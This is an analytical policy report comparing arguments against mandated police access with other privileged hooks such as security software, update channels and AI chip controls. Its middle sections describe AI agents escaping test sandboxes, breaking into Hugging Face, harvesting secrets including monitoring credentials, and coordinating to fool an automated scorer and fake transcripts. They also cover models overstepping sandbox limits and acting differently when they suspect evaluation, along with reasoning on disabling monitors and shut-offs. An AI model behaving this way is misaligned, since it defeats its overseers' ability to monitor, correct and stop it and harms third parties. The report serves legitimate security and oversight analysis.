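The bill was not law in early December 2026. In July, three export-control measures aimed at China were proposed for the defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures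 pass at up to 65 percent. The measures included location trackers on some chips.

### The premises applied to each hook

Abelson and colleagues wrote about police access and did not apply their premises to these products, so the table is this report's analysis. Its first three rows cover the premises that access exists for all users, that it stays available, and that someone holds it. The other three cover conditions that made police access more dangerous or harder to govern. The premise that access works the same way for a thief has no row because it holds for every column. A sensor, an agent or a chip executes a correctly authenticated command whether an employee, a criminal or an AI system sends it.

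| Condition | Key escrow for police | Security software | Update channels | Remote management | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code for all users | Yes | Yes, for one vendor's customers | Yes, for one product | Yes, but on separate servers | Probably, at least for exported chips |
| Permanent availability | Yes, within hours | Yes, day and night | Partly, makers sign occasionally | Yes, day and night | Occasional for location, constant for licences |
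| Few holders | Depends on the design | One vendor, plus each customer's staff | Usually one maker | No, thousands of providers | Yes, a maker or a government |
| Secrecy | Yes | No, the owner installed it | No | No | No |
| Many jurisdictions | Yes | Yes, for a global vendor | Yes, for a global maker | Less often | Yes |
| No way to opt out | Yes | No, the owner can remove it | Usually no | No, the client can cancel | Yes, if the law requires it |

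The first row does not always hold, because a vendor can send an update to one customer in a hundred before sending it to the rest, so customers running identical software need not be exposed at the same time. In 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the sensor, but that setting did not cover the configuration files.

The hooks differ more clearly in how available they must be. A company that signs a few dozen updates a year can keep its key in a vault and take it out for each one. Security software and remote management are useful only if staff can act on a machine at any hour, so their controls are always online. In this respect they are closer than update keys to the escrow system that police asked for in 1997, which had to respond within two hours.

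The closest parallel to an escrow holder is RSA, a security company whose small hardware tokens each calculate login codes from a stored seed key. In 2011 intruders stole seed keys that RSA had kept, though no government required it to keep them. Abelson and colleagues call this theft far more serious than the 2014 hack of Sony. It made the tokens less secure for RSA's customers, although nothing had been stolen from the customers themselves.

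Jurisdiction also matters for products that nobody designed for police. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The department reasoned that Russia's government could direct the company to use the software's deep access to install malicious code or withhold updates. It published no proof that Kaspersky had done this to American customers. Abelson and colleagues point out that police who plant monitoring software would prefer antivirus companies not to detect it, so governments other than Russia's also have reasons to want influence over these vendors.

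Secrecy and the lack of an opt-out mostly do not carry over. Owners know the security software is there because they bought it. Researchers can install and analyse it, and CrowdStrike notes that outside researchers studied the July 2024 bug alongside its own staff. A hidden police function gets no such scrutiny. Even so, thousands of organisations ran the altered version of Orion for months without noticing anything wrong. The owner is also often an employer, whose office workers may not know what the security team can see on their laptops and usually cannot remove the software.

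A law can require a hook and still let users turn it off. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require makers of most connected products to provide security updates. Where automatic updates are suitable, makers must switch them on by default and give users an easy way to opt out. The owner of an exported AI chip would have no such choice if the secretary made location checks compulsory, because the checks are meant to catch the owner.

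### A stolen key reads, a stolen hook acts

A thief with an escrow key can read messages and sometimes forge them, but cannot control the phones at either end. Someone who controls an update channel can install a program that copies messages before the phone encrypts them, and can also delete or alter messages or disable the phone. They can read old messages without having recorded the traffic, because any messages the owner has kept are on the phone.

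Damage from a hook can also outlast the hook. Once an escrow agent replaces a stolen key, messages sent afterwards are safe again, but an intruder who has used a hook once to install another way in no longer needs the hook. This is why the US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion in December 2020 instead of waiting for a clean update, and why the agencies then had to search the rest of their networks.

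Stopping machines is at least hard to hide. The intruders in Athens listened for months, and those at SolarWinds went undetected for longer, but the faulty CrowdStrike file and the Kaseya attack came to light within hours. A stopped machine can also usually be restarted, while an intercepted message can't be made secret again. But even a few days of disruption can be expensive. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024. People could die if hospitals or power companies had to wait as long for repairs.

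Defenders can also use a hook to repair a system, whereas an escrow key can't help them after a theft. SolarWinds and Kaseya both shipped corrected software to customers, and CrowdStrike's corrected file reached machines that could still connect.

### What removal would cost the owner

Unlike removing updates, removing an escrow key from a messaging app does not make its users easier to hack, so the case against police access is simple in this respect.

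In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March for supported versions. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health service organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. A working update channel would have protected many of them if they had used it promptly.

Some invented figures show what an owner has to weigh. Suppose that a computer without updates has a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year and one with updates has a 1 percent chance. Let h be the yearly chance that an intruder takes over the update channel and reaches every machine. The owner is better off without updates only if

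1% + h > 5%

approximately, which means that h must exceed 4 percent, or one takeover every 25 years. If h is 0.1 percent, the owner should clearly keep the updates.

For a country with a million such computers, the same figures imply about 50,000 break-ins a year without updates. With updates, they imply about 10,000 in a normal year and, about once in a thousand years, a million at the same time. The average still strongly favours updates, but it leaves out the added harm of simultaneous failures. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to the next hospital, unless every hospital's computers fail on the same morning. Barr's comparison of percentages had this weakness when he used it to defend police access, and a vendor who defends a hook with average figures makes the same mistake.

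Owners therefore have good reasons to keep most hooks, but society also has an interest in how many machines depend on each one. Replacing one vendor with ten would reduce the worst-case damage, but it would also give attackers ten companies to target. Vendors can also limit the damage without giving up the protection, for example by staging releases.

Chip controls fit this calculation less well, because they protect someone other than the chips' owner. A data centre in Malaysia gains little from proving to the US government where its chips are, though it might benefit if the chips were stolen or if the proof let it buy more. ETO shows that the bill's sponsors had the second benefit in mind when they wrote of larger and more streamlined shipments to partner countries. Otherwise, the owner bears the risk of the hook and the United States gets the benefit, much as with a phone that contains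 a key for the police.

### Between the company safe and the ground-controlled airliner

Abelson and colleagues accept stored keys in some settings. They note that many companies already keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, so if investigators suspect a trader at a London bank of fraud, police can serve a decryption notice on the bank's chief executive. Suspects may still use other encryption or say they have forgotten a password, but in Abelson and colleagues' view the arrangement "works tolerably well" for a company, or within a reasonably well-regulated industry in one country. They object that it does not scale to all the world's technologies and legal systems.

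At the other extreme, they compare mandated access to controlling every airliner from the ground. They object to that scheme's complexity and international scope as well as its risks, and say nobody really takes it seriously.

Their reasons suggest where each defensive product would fall between these two cases, though they did not place any there themselves. A company that manages its own computers with its own server is close to the bank. The same organisation holds the access and owns the computers, it answers to one country's courts, and a break-in harms mainly that company. An outside service provider is further from the bank, because one careless provider exposes all its clients, as the providers that used Kaseya did.

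In security software, the customer's console resembles the bank, because it reaches only that customer's machines. The vendor's release system more closely resembles the airliner, because it can stop computers at airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at once. A large maker's update channel has the same reach and can usually change more.

Yet update channels also show a weakness in the airliner comparison. They give one company control over a huge number of machines around the world, and almost every security expert recommends using them. A control's reach and complexity are therefore not enough to determine whether it is worth having. Abelson and colleagues could soundly reply that updates are necessary and that ground control would rarely be used, but that argument depends on the benefits as well as the dangers.

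Location checks on AI chips fall somewhere in the middle. They apply across borders and owners cannot refuse them, but they reveal only where a chip is, and an inspector could do much of the same work in person. A compulsory remote shut-off would be the closest of all to the ground-controlled airliner, because it would let an outsider stop machines in many countries against their owners' will, and removing it would not make those owners any less safe.

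## What changes when the intruder is a misaligned AI

Abelson and colleagues had criminals, spies and corrupt insiders in mind. A misaligned AI could do much of what those intruders do, but it may differ in four ways. It may already hold valid credentials, it can search for flaws quickly and in many copies, those copies can work together, and it may gain more from disabling a defence than from reading anyone's data. An incident in July 2026 provides evidence on all four points, ranging from strong to thin.

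### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model is shown a flaw in a piece of software and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but some escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

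According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", which process datasets for its website. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters. A shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), describes the workers as dozens of servers, though several workers can share one machine.

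On 19 July, in a separate episode, agents inside OpenAI's own network read 956 secrets from a central store of keys and credentials. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI says the attacks on its own network did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, so the two figures should be kept separate.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's network or try to confirm OpenAI's report, so the figures of 41 workers and 956 secrets come from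 OpenAI alone. OpenAI says outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. The company is unlikely to have inflated either figure, because both are embarrassing for it.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent and never intended for release, did most of the damage. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part while running with reduced safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

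The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the right flag but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

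This motive is only partly reassuring. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. An AI can therefore start acquiring keys without a grand ambition, because keys help with almost any goal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

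### An insider with a valid login

The third premise of the case against exceptional access is that anyone who holds that access has staff who might abuse it. The staff now include AI agents, which need passwords and permissions to do useful work. OpenAI gave its test agents a shared login for downloading software, and the agents used it to leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. Later they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet.

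In both cases the system accepted the user as valid. A login check can confirm that an agent has permission to enter, but not that it is still doing what its developers intended. The same is true of human employees, but an employer can also interview them, check their references and have them prosecuted if they steal, none of which works on a model.

A mandate could place exceptional access inside an AI agent. Khoo and colleagues write that Canada's Bill C-22 may cover chatbots and AI agents, and that officials could order their providers to help monitor users. An agent that manages someone's email can already read the messages, so end-to-end encryption would not protect them from such an order. If the agent were misaligned, it could misuse this monitoring function without having to break into anything.

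Recent tests suggest that developers can make models respect boundaries much more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

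This is a large improvement, but 3.1 percent is still about one scenario in 32. If the same rate applied independently to fifty tasks, the chance that the model would overstep at least once would be

1 − 0.969^50 ≈ 79 percent.

The true rate could be much lower, because real tasks may offer fewer temptations than a test designed to tempt the model. It could also be higher, because the model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

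### Many copies and one flaw

A gang of human hackers has to recruit and train people, and its members need sleep. According to METR, OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Most never joined the attack, but more than 50 were using the main channel within a few hours of its first message. They found several flaws that the software's makers had not known about, and an agent that discovered a method could pass it to the others at once.

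The agents also organised themselves. METR estimates that one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others developed signals for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or asking everyone to wait. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own test results so that the group could learn from them. Coordination could also override an agent's caution. One agent paused after recognising that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

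Agents duplicated each other's work, and some ignored requests to stop interfering. But OpenAI had never meant the agents to communicate at all, so the incident probably doesn't show the best a group of models could do.

Copies of an AI model that share information undermine the assumption that key holders fail independently. Splitting an escrow key into shares held by five independent guards can cut the yearly chance of losing it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. But if copies of one model guard all five shares, and the model has a 1 percent chance of a fault that would lead every copy to betray its owner, the chance of losing the key is 1 in 100, as if the owner had only one guard.

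AI has also made it much easier to search for flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series, so that they could secure their software. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that the project had found 23,019 bugs, of which 6,202 were confirmed or suspected to be of high or critical severity. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

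The search now extends to the mathematics of encryption. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027.

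The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered the discovery new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used public-key standard. Nobody outside a small group can yet say which access mechanisms, if any, are at risk.

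The statement still matters for exceptional access because an escrow system depends for years on the algorithm it chooses. If that algorithm proved weak, an attacker could recover session keys from recorded traffic without stealing anything from the escrow agent. A similar weakness in a signature algorithm could let an attacker forge a software update. Every encrypted product faces this danger, but escrow adds another mechanism that would have to be replaced, and replacement can be slow. The weak export ciphers of the 1990s were still causing security problems fifteen years after the rules that led to them had ended.

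### Disabling the defence

A spy who reads a minister's messages wants the phone to keep working and the minister to keep using it. A misaligned AI may have different priorities, because people who notice what it is doing can shut it down or retrain it. Monitoring tools and remote shut-offs would then obstruct its other plans, whatever those were, and controlling one of them could be more useful to it than reading large numbers of private messages.

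This is why the sensor credentials among the 956 secrets attracted attention. OpenAI does not say what they would have allowed the agents to do, or report that the agents used them. They might have let an intruder switch off sensors, or only submit data to the monitoring system. The agents read everything they could reach in that store, so they were not necessarily looking for these credentials.

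Better evidence is that the agents researched ways to edit, delete or fake the transcripts of their work to hide their cheating from the scorer. METR found successful faking, all of it small-scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

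The agents attacked a system that judged them, but that system was a test scorer, not a security team. The idea that a misaligned AI would deliberately attack its guards still rests mostly on an argument about incentives. Human intruders disable defences too. The Athens hackers turned off a log, and REvil switched off antivirus software before encrypting its victims' files. They did this to get recordings or a ransom, whereas for an AI trying to avoid shutdown, disabling defences could be the main goal.

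If the argument about incentives is right, it applies more strongly to security software and shut-off controls than to police access to messages. A stolen escrow key might help an AI find passwords in people's conversations, but it would not stop anyone from switching the AI off.

### Who checks the access again

In a speech on 8 October 2026, Senator Woo used AI incidents to argue against mandated access. He told senators that disclosures since the House of Commons passed Bill C-22 in June had materially changed the evidence. He began with the Hugging Face incident and acknowledged that the tests had involved reduced safeguards. The Senate rejected his encryption amendment two months later.

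His other examples came from Google, Australia and Canada. Google had described an attacker who used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Australia had disclosed that an AI agent gained unauthorised access to files in its Medicare statistics portal in June, though the notification came only in September. Canada's Cyber Centre had warned of a campaign that used AI to attack internet-connected industrial controllers. It had also acknowledged reports of suspected AI agents targeting government websites, with no indication that they had compromised government systems.

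Woo distinguished agents that act unexpectedly from hostile people who use AI deliberately, and said that the events were not a list of confirmed government breaches. As he described them, none involved mandated access. He made the connection to mandated access through older cases, citing a warning from the privacy commissioner that Canadian access systems could expose providers to attacks like Salt Typhoon's, and a leaked NSA document on exploiting other countries' lawful intercept systems. He saw AI as a reason to reassess an existing danger.

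That inference is sound about the direction of the risk, because a mechanism already worth attacking is in more danger if intruders of any kind become faster and more numerous. But the incidents provide little evidence of how much more, because nobody has reported an AI agent reaching a lawful intercept system on its own initiative. Woo also conceded in October that none of his examples showed that AI had broken strong encryption. The joint statement in December partly filled that gap, but the companies disclosed too little for anyone to apply it to a particular access system.

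In the most original part of the speech, Woo posed a hypothetical in which a provider builds an access capability for one target and experts judge it safe. Later, a more capable AI system discovers that the capability also exposes other users. Woo asked who must reassess the capability and whether anyone could suspend its use immediately.

Khoo and colleagues had found a related gap in June. Under the bill's original text, the minister had to weigh the risks when issuing an order, but nobody had to reassess them if circumstances changed. In Australia, a technical capability notice lasts at most a year, and the government must issue a new one to keep the requirement in force. The House's amendments limited Canadian ministerial orders to two years, which should force some review at renewal. But Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so a judgement about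 what an attacker could do might be badly out of date well before an order came up for renewal.

The provider could act sooner by using its right to refuse, but it would first have to discover the problem without freely consulting outside researchers, and it would risk the daily penalties if a court later disagreed. Woo's second question was why the bill relied on providers to decline unsafe demands when it could forbid the government from making them. In practice, relying on the provider means that it could suspend the capability at its own risk.

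*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* reports that a Citizen Lab researcher made a similar case in The Globe and Mail on 9 October. The researcher argued that AI-driven threats had changed significantly since June, cited the OpenAI incident and the alarm over Mythos, and concluded that officials misread the threat if they assume companies can find "safe ways" to weaken security. Citizen Lab's June brief had hardly used this argument and treated AI mainly as a surveillance tool for governments, so the emphasis on AI attackers seems to be a response to later events.

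The government's published answers do not really address the AI argument. A spokesperson for the public safety minister repeated in October that the bill neither allows nor compels the introduction of systemic vulnerabilities. The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026) lists Senator Baltej Dhillon as a defender of the bill's framework for access capabilities. In December he said that Woo's amendment would put the country back to step one. According to Geist, Dhillon conceded when Woo pressed him that the amendment would not change the bill's data-retention rules or new police powers.

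The best reply to this argument came from Canada's signals intelligence agency, before the argument was made. According to briefing notes from May, the agency thinks that malicious cyber activity already exists and that the bill would improve security by replacing ad hoc arrangements with standardised, managed ones. Engineers can inspect one well-designed system more thoroughly than dozens of improvised ones. But if many providers use the same design, an AI that finds a flaw in it can use that flaw against all of them. Standardisation would help only if the inspection were good enough to outweigh that risk.

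### If ordinary flaws are enough

One objection is that an AI able to break into Hugging Face doesn't need a government's access mechanism. The incident supports this objection, because the agents got in through leaked credentials and ordinary software flaws. Salt Typhoon also seems to have entered at least some carriers by ordinary routes.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many people the intruder wants to reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into one phone costs $100 and taking over an access mechanism for a million phones costs $10 million. An intruder who wants one person's messages would spend far less by breaking into that person's phone. Getting everybody's messages that way would cost $100 million, ten times as much as taking over the mechanism.

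If AI reduces both costs to a tenth, a mass attack costs $1 million through the mechanism and $10 million phone by phone, so the mechanism still makes it ten times cheaper. AI would make the mechanism irrelevant only if it lowered the cost of ordinary break-ins much faster than the cost of attacking the mechanism. That could happen, because a government would presumably guard an escrow key better than most people guard their phones. Nobody has evidence on how the two costs are changing.

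Defenders can also repair ordinary flaws, and AI is helping them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program can check such a proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the proof impossible. This kind of work used to be extremely slow; verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

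Each proof rules out a class of flaws in one piece of software, but an intruder can look for another piece to attack. For example, one set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake.

Repair is also slower than discovery. When Risky Bulletin reported on the Mythos project, people had confirmed more than 1,500 of the serious bugs, but just under 100 had patches. An attacker with a similar model could exploit the unpatched ones in the meantime. Governments are trying to keep up. In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was among the organisations that gained access to Mythos (Reevely and Osman, 2026, *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*).

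If AI eventually helps defenders remove most ordinary flaws, the objection becomes weaker, because a company cannot remove a mechanism the law requires it to keep. Better proofs would not solve this, because a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and under a mandate the specification includes the access function. Even a flawless proof would only confirm that the function opens for anyone with the right key. It could usefully rule out many bugs around the function, but it could not establish whether the person or program using the key should have it.

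So a misaligned AI may well get into a network through ordinary flaws in the next few years. What it can do once inside depends partly on what it finds. OpenAI's store of secrets was useful to an intruder because it put many valuable keys in one place and kept them available to computers around the clock, as an escrow agent's store would. No law required OpenAI to build it. Large companies use such stores because the alternative, passwords scattered through thousands of files, is usually worse.

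### The hooks that stop an AI

The more serious objection is that people would also use privileged access to stop a misaligned AI. Without central controls, someone would have to find and shut down each copy separately, possibly while the AI was making more.

OpenAI's response supports this. A security-monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July, which began the investigation. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for their messages. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models. To do this so quickly, they needed far-reaching control over OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has responded to the incident by adding hooks. It is installing more sensors and building a tool that can halt test runs across the whole company.

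But controls help only if people use them in time. The same monitoring tool had warned of suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but the agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident.

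The objection is therefore a good reason to keep security hooks, but a weak reason to give police access to encrypted messages. An escrow key cannot disconnect a machine, cancel a password or stop a program. Police might use it to read messages between people who were deliberately running a harmful AI, which would help an investigation. The key would not help much against agents that communicate through channels nobody knew existed, as OpenAI's did.

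A remote shut-off for AI chips is a harder case. The chip's owner bears the risk of a shut-off meant to catch smugglers and gets little in return, but may benefit as much as anyone from one meant to stop a dangerous AI. However, the AI running on those chips would have a strong reason to disable the shut-off, and an AI running elsewhere might use it to stop computers that defenders needed. A shut-off that is more effective against a misaligned AI could also do more damage if one took it over.

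The events of 19 July show how close the two uses can be. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 GMT. At 14:43, two hours and forty minutes later, agents reached the store that held the credentials for that tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

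## Safeguards for privileged hooks and what they cost

On 11 March 2026 attackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to Alston & Bird, press reports blamed a pro-Iranian group, which had got into the network and used Microsoft Intune, Stryker's device-management tool. Remote wiping is a standard Intune function, useful when someone loses a laptop. A week later CISA (2026) urged organisations to secure such tools, partly by requiring a second administrator to approve wipes and other high-impact changes.

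Other safeguards could let an organisation keep a hook with less risk. Each weakens a premise of the case against exceptional access, but also makes the hook slower or less useful.

| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several holders | One holder can lose the access | Several people must be on call |
| Keys kept offline | The access is always available | Each use takes hours or days |
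| Credentials that expire quickly | The access is always available | The hook fails if the login service fails |
| Staged updates | The access reaches every user | The last customers wait for protection |
| Narrow commands | A thief can do whatever the holder can | Staff cannot improvise |
| Public logs | A thief's use looks like the holder's | Someone has to watch the log |
| Local override | The access reaches every user | Owners can block commands that would help them |
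| Legal right to remove an unsafe hook | The access stays available for years | The hook covers fewer machines |

### Two approvers out of three

Suppose three administrators guard a hook and any two must agree before it acts. An intruder has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over any one of their accounts. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of losing at least two accounts is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

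The first term covers the three ways to lose exactly two accounts, and the second covers losing all three. With a single administrator the risk would be 1 percent, so the rule cuts it by a factor of more than thirty.

Now add a 0.5 percent chance of a single event that takes all three accounts:

0.5% + 99.5% × 0.03% ≈ 0.53%.

A lone administrator exposed to the same event would face a risk of about 1.5 percent, so the rule is now only about three times safer. Adding administrators would hardly help. Requiring three of five to agree would cut the independent part of the risk to 0.001 percent, but the total would still be about 0.5 percent.

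Two approvals can fail together for mundane reasons. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) says that in most attacks of the Stryker type, the intruder takes over one administrator's account and uses it to create another with wider powers. An intruder who can do that may also be able to supply the second approval. CISA partly addresses this by also advising a second approval for changes to administrators' roles. But if all three administrators log in through one supplier's software, a flaw in that software could still expose them all.

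AI agents are tempting as approvers because they answer in seconds at any hour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and adds a human approver for high-stakes ones. Using several copies of one model would provide little more protection than using a single approver.

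Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions φ was 0.39, which made nine judges worth about 2.2. By the same formula three judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

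Larger comparisons show similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

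All three studies measured honest mistakes on test questions. They don't show how often a trick that fools one model would fool another, or whether two models would help the same intruder, so the 0.5 percent figure above is still invented. A human approver tends to fail for different reasons than a model does, though someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

An approval rule can also fail by blocking a command that should go through, and a misaligned AI might want to block a shut-off command. Under a two-of-three rule, it would have to disable two approvers to block the shut-off, just as it would need two to misuse it. If all three had to agree, it would need all three to misuse the command but could block it by disabling one. The stricter rule therefore suits a command that wipes machines better than one that stops a dangerous program.

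### Keys in a safe and passwords that expire

A remote intruder cannot copy a key that is kept offline. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, stores the master signing key for the top of that system this way. Staff take it out about four times a year, and at least three of the seven outside volunteers assigned to the site must attend. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one of these ceremonies by several days, but this did no harm because each ceremony prepares signatures for months ahead. Offline keys suit planned work like this, but not a hook that staff may need at short notice.

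The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend replacing long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when a job is finished. A thief may be able to use a stolen password for as long as 90 days if it lasts that long, but for no more than an hour if it is a one-hour credential. Short-lived credentials do little against an intruder who needs only minutes, or who controls the account and can request a new credential.

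The agencies also warn about systems that check permission once, at start-up, and keep relying on it after it should have expired. Checking permission for every command fixes this but makes the hook depend on the login service, so defenders lose the hook if an intruder disables that service. Organisations often prepare for this by keeping an emergency account with its password in a safe, but that account restores a little of the permanent access they were trying to remove.

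### Smaller releases and narrower commands

CrowdStrike changed how it releases configuration files after one of them crashed 8.5 million machines in July 2024. In its own analysis, the company concluded that such files "should be deployed in a staged rollout", according to CRN's *CrowdStrike*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the company planned to send them first to a small "canary" group and then to progressively larger ones, with closer monitoring. If the faulty file had gone first to 1 percent of the machines that crashed, and someone had noticed the problem before the next stage, about 85,000 would have crashed.

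Staging delays files that are often urgent. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* reports that the faulty file was meant to detect a technique CrowdStrike had newly observed in attacks. If a staged release takes a day, some customers go without the new protection for that day. Staging also works much better against accidents than against attackers, because a malicious update can stay inactive until it has reached everyone. The code hidden in SolarWinds' product stayed dormant for up to two weeks.

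CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over how they deploy these files, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. A hospital could let other organisations receive them first. This is a limited form of local override, and owners can misuse it by putting off updates they need. A full override of a shut-off would have to be out of reach of the software that the shut-off is meant to stop. Otherwise, an AI with administrator rights on a machine could use the override to keep itself running.

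Narrow commands limit the damage even when the wrong person gives them. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical AI agent that installs security patches and can change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. An agent that could only install signed patches could not have changed the logs. At Stryker, a cap on how many devices one account could wipe in an hour might have given staff time to react. The drawback is that staff facing a new kind of attack may need a command that nobody thought to include.

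A public log would make secret updates harder to send. The software maker would publish the hash of every update in the log, and customers' machines would refuse any update missing from it. This could expose a special version the maker had prepared for one suspect's phone. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the maker would have logged the altered update as its own.

Emergency commands are less suitable for a public log, because an intruder could read it to learn which machines the defenders had found. A private log can still help if the intruder cannot edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete records.

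### Out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft responded to the 2024 outage mainly by rebuilding the way security products connect to Windows, so that they need less code in the kernel. It announced a private preview of the new platform for security companies in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), and made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

Microsoft's *What's next* explains that Windows itself now monitors activity such as file changes and program launches. It passes these events to the security product, which runs outside the kernel, much like an ordinary program, and can have Windows block them. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running. The platform also includes tools for recovering from start-up problems like those the faulty CrowdStrike file caused.

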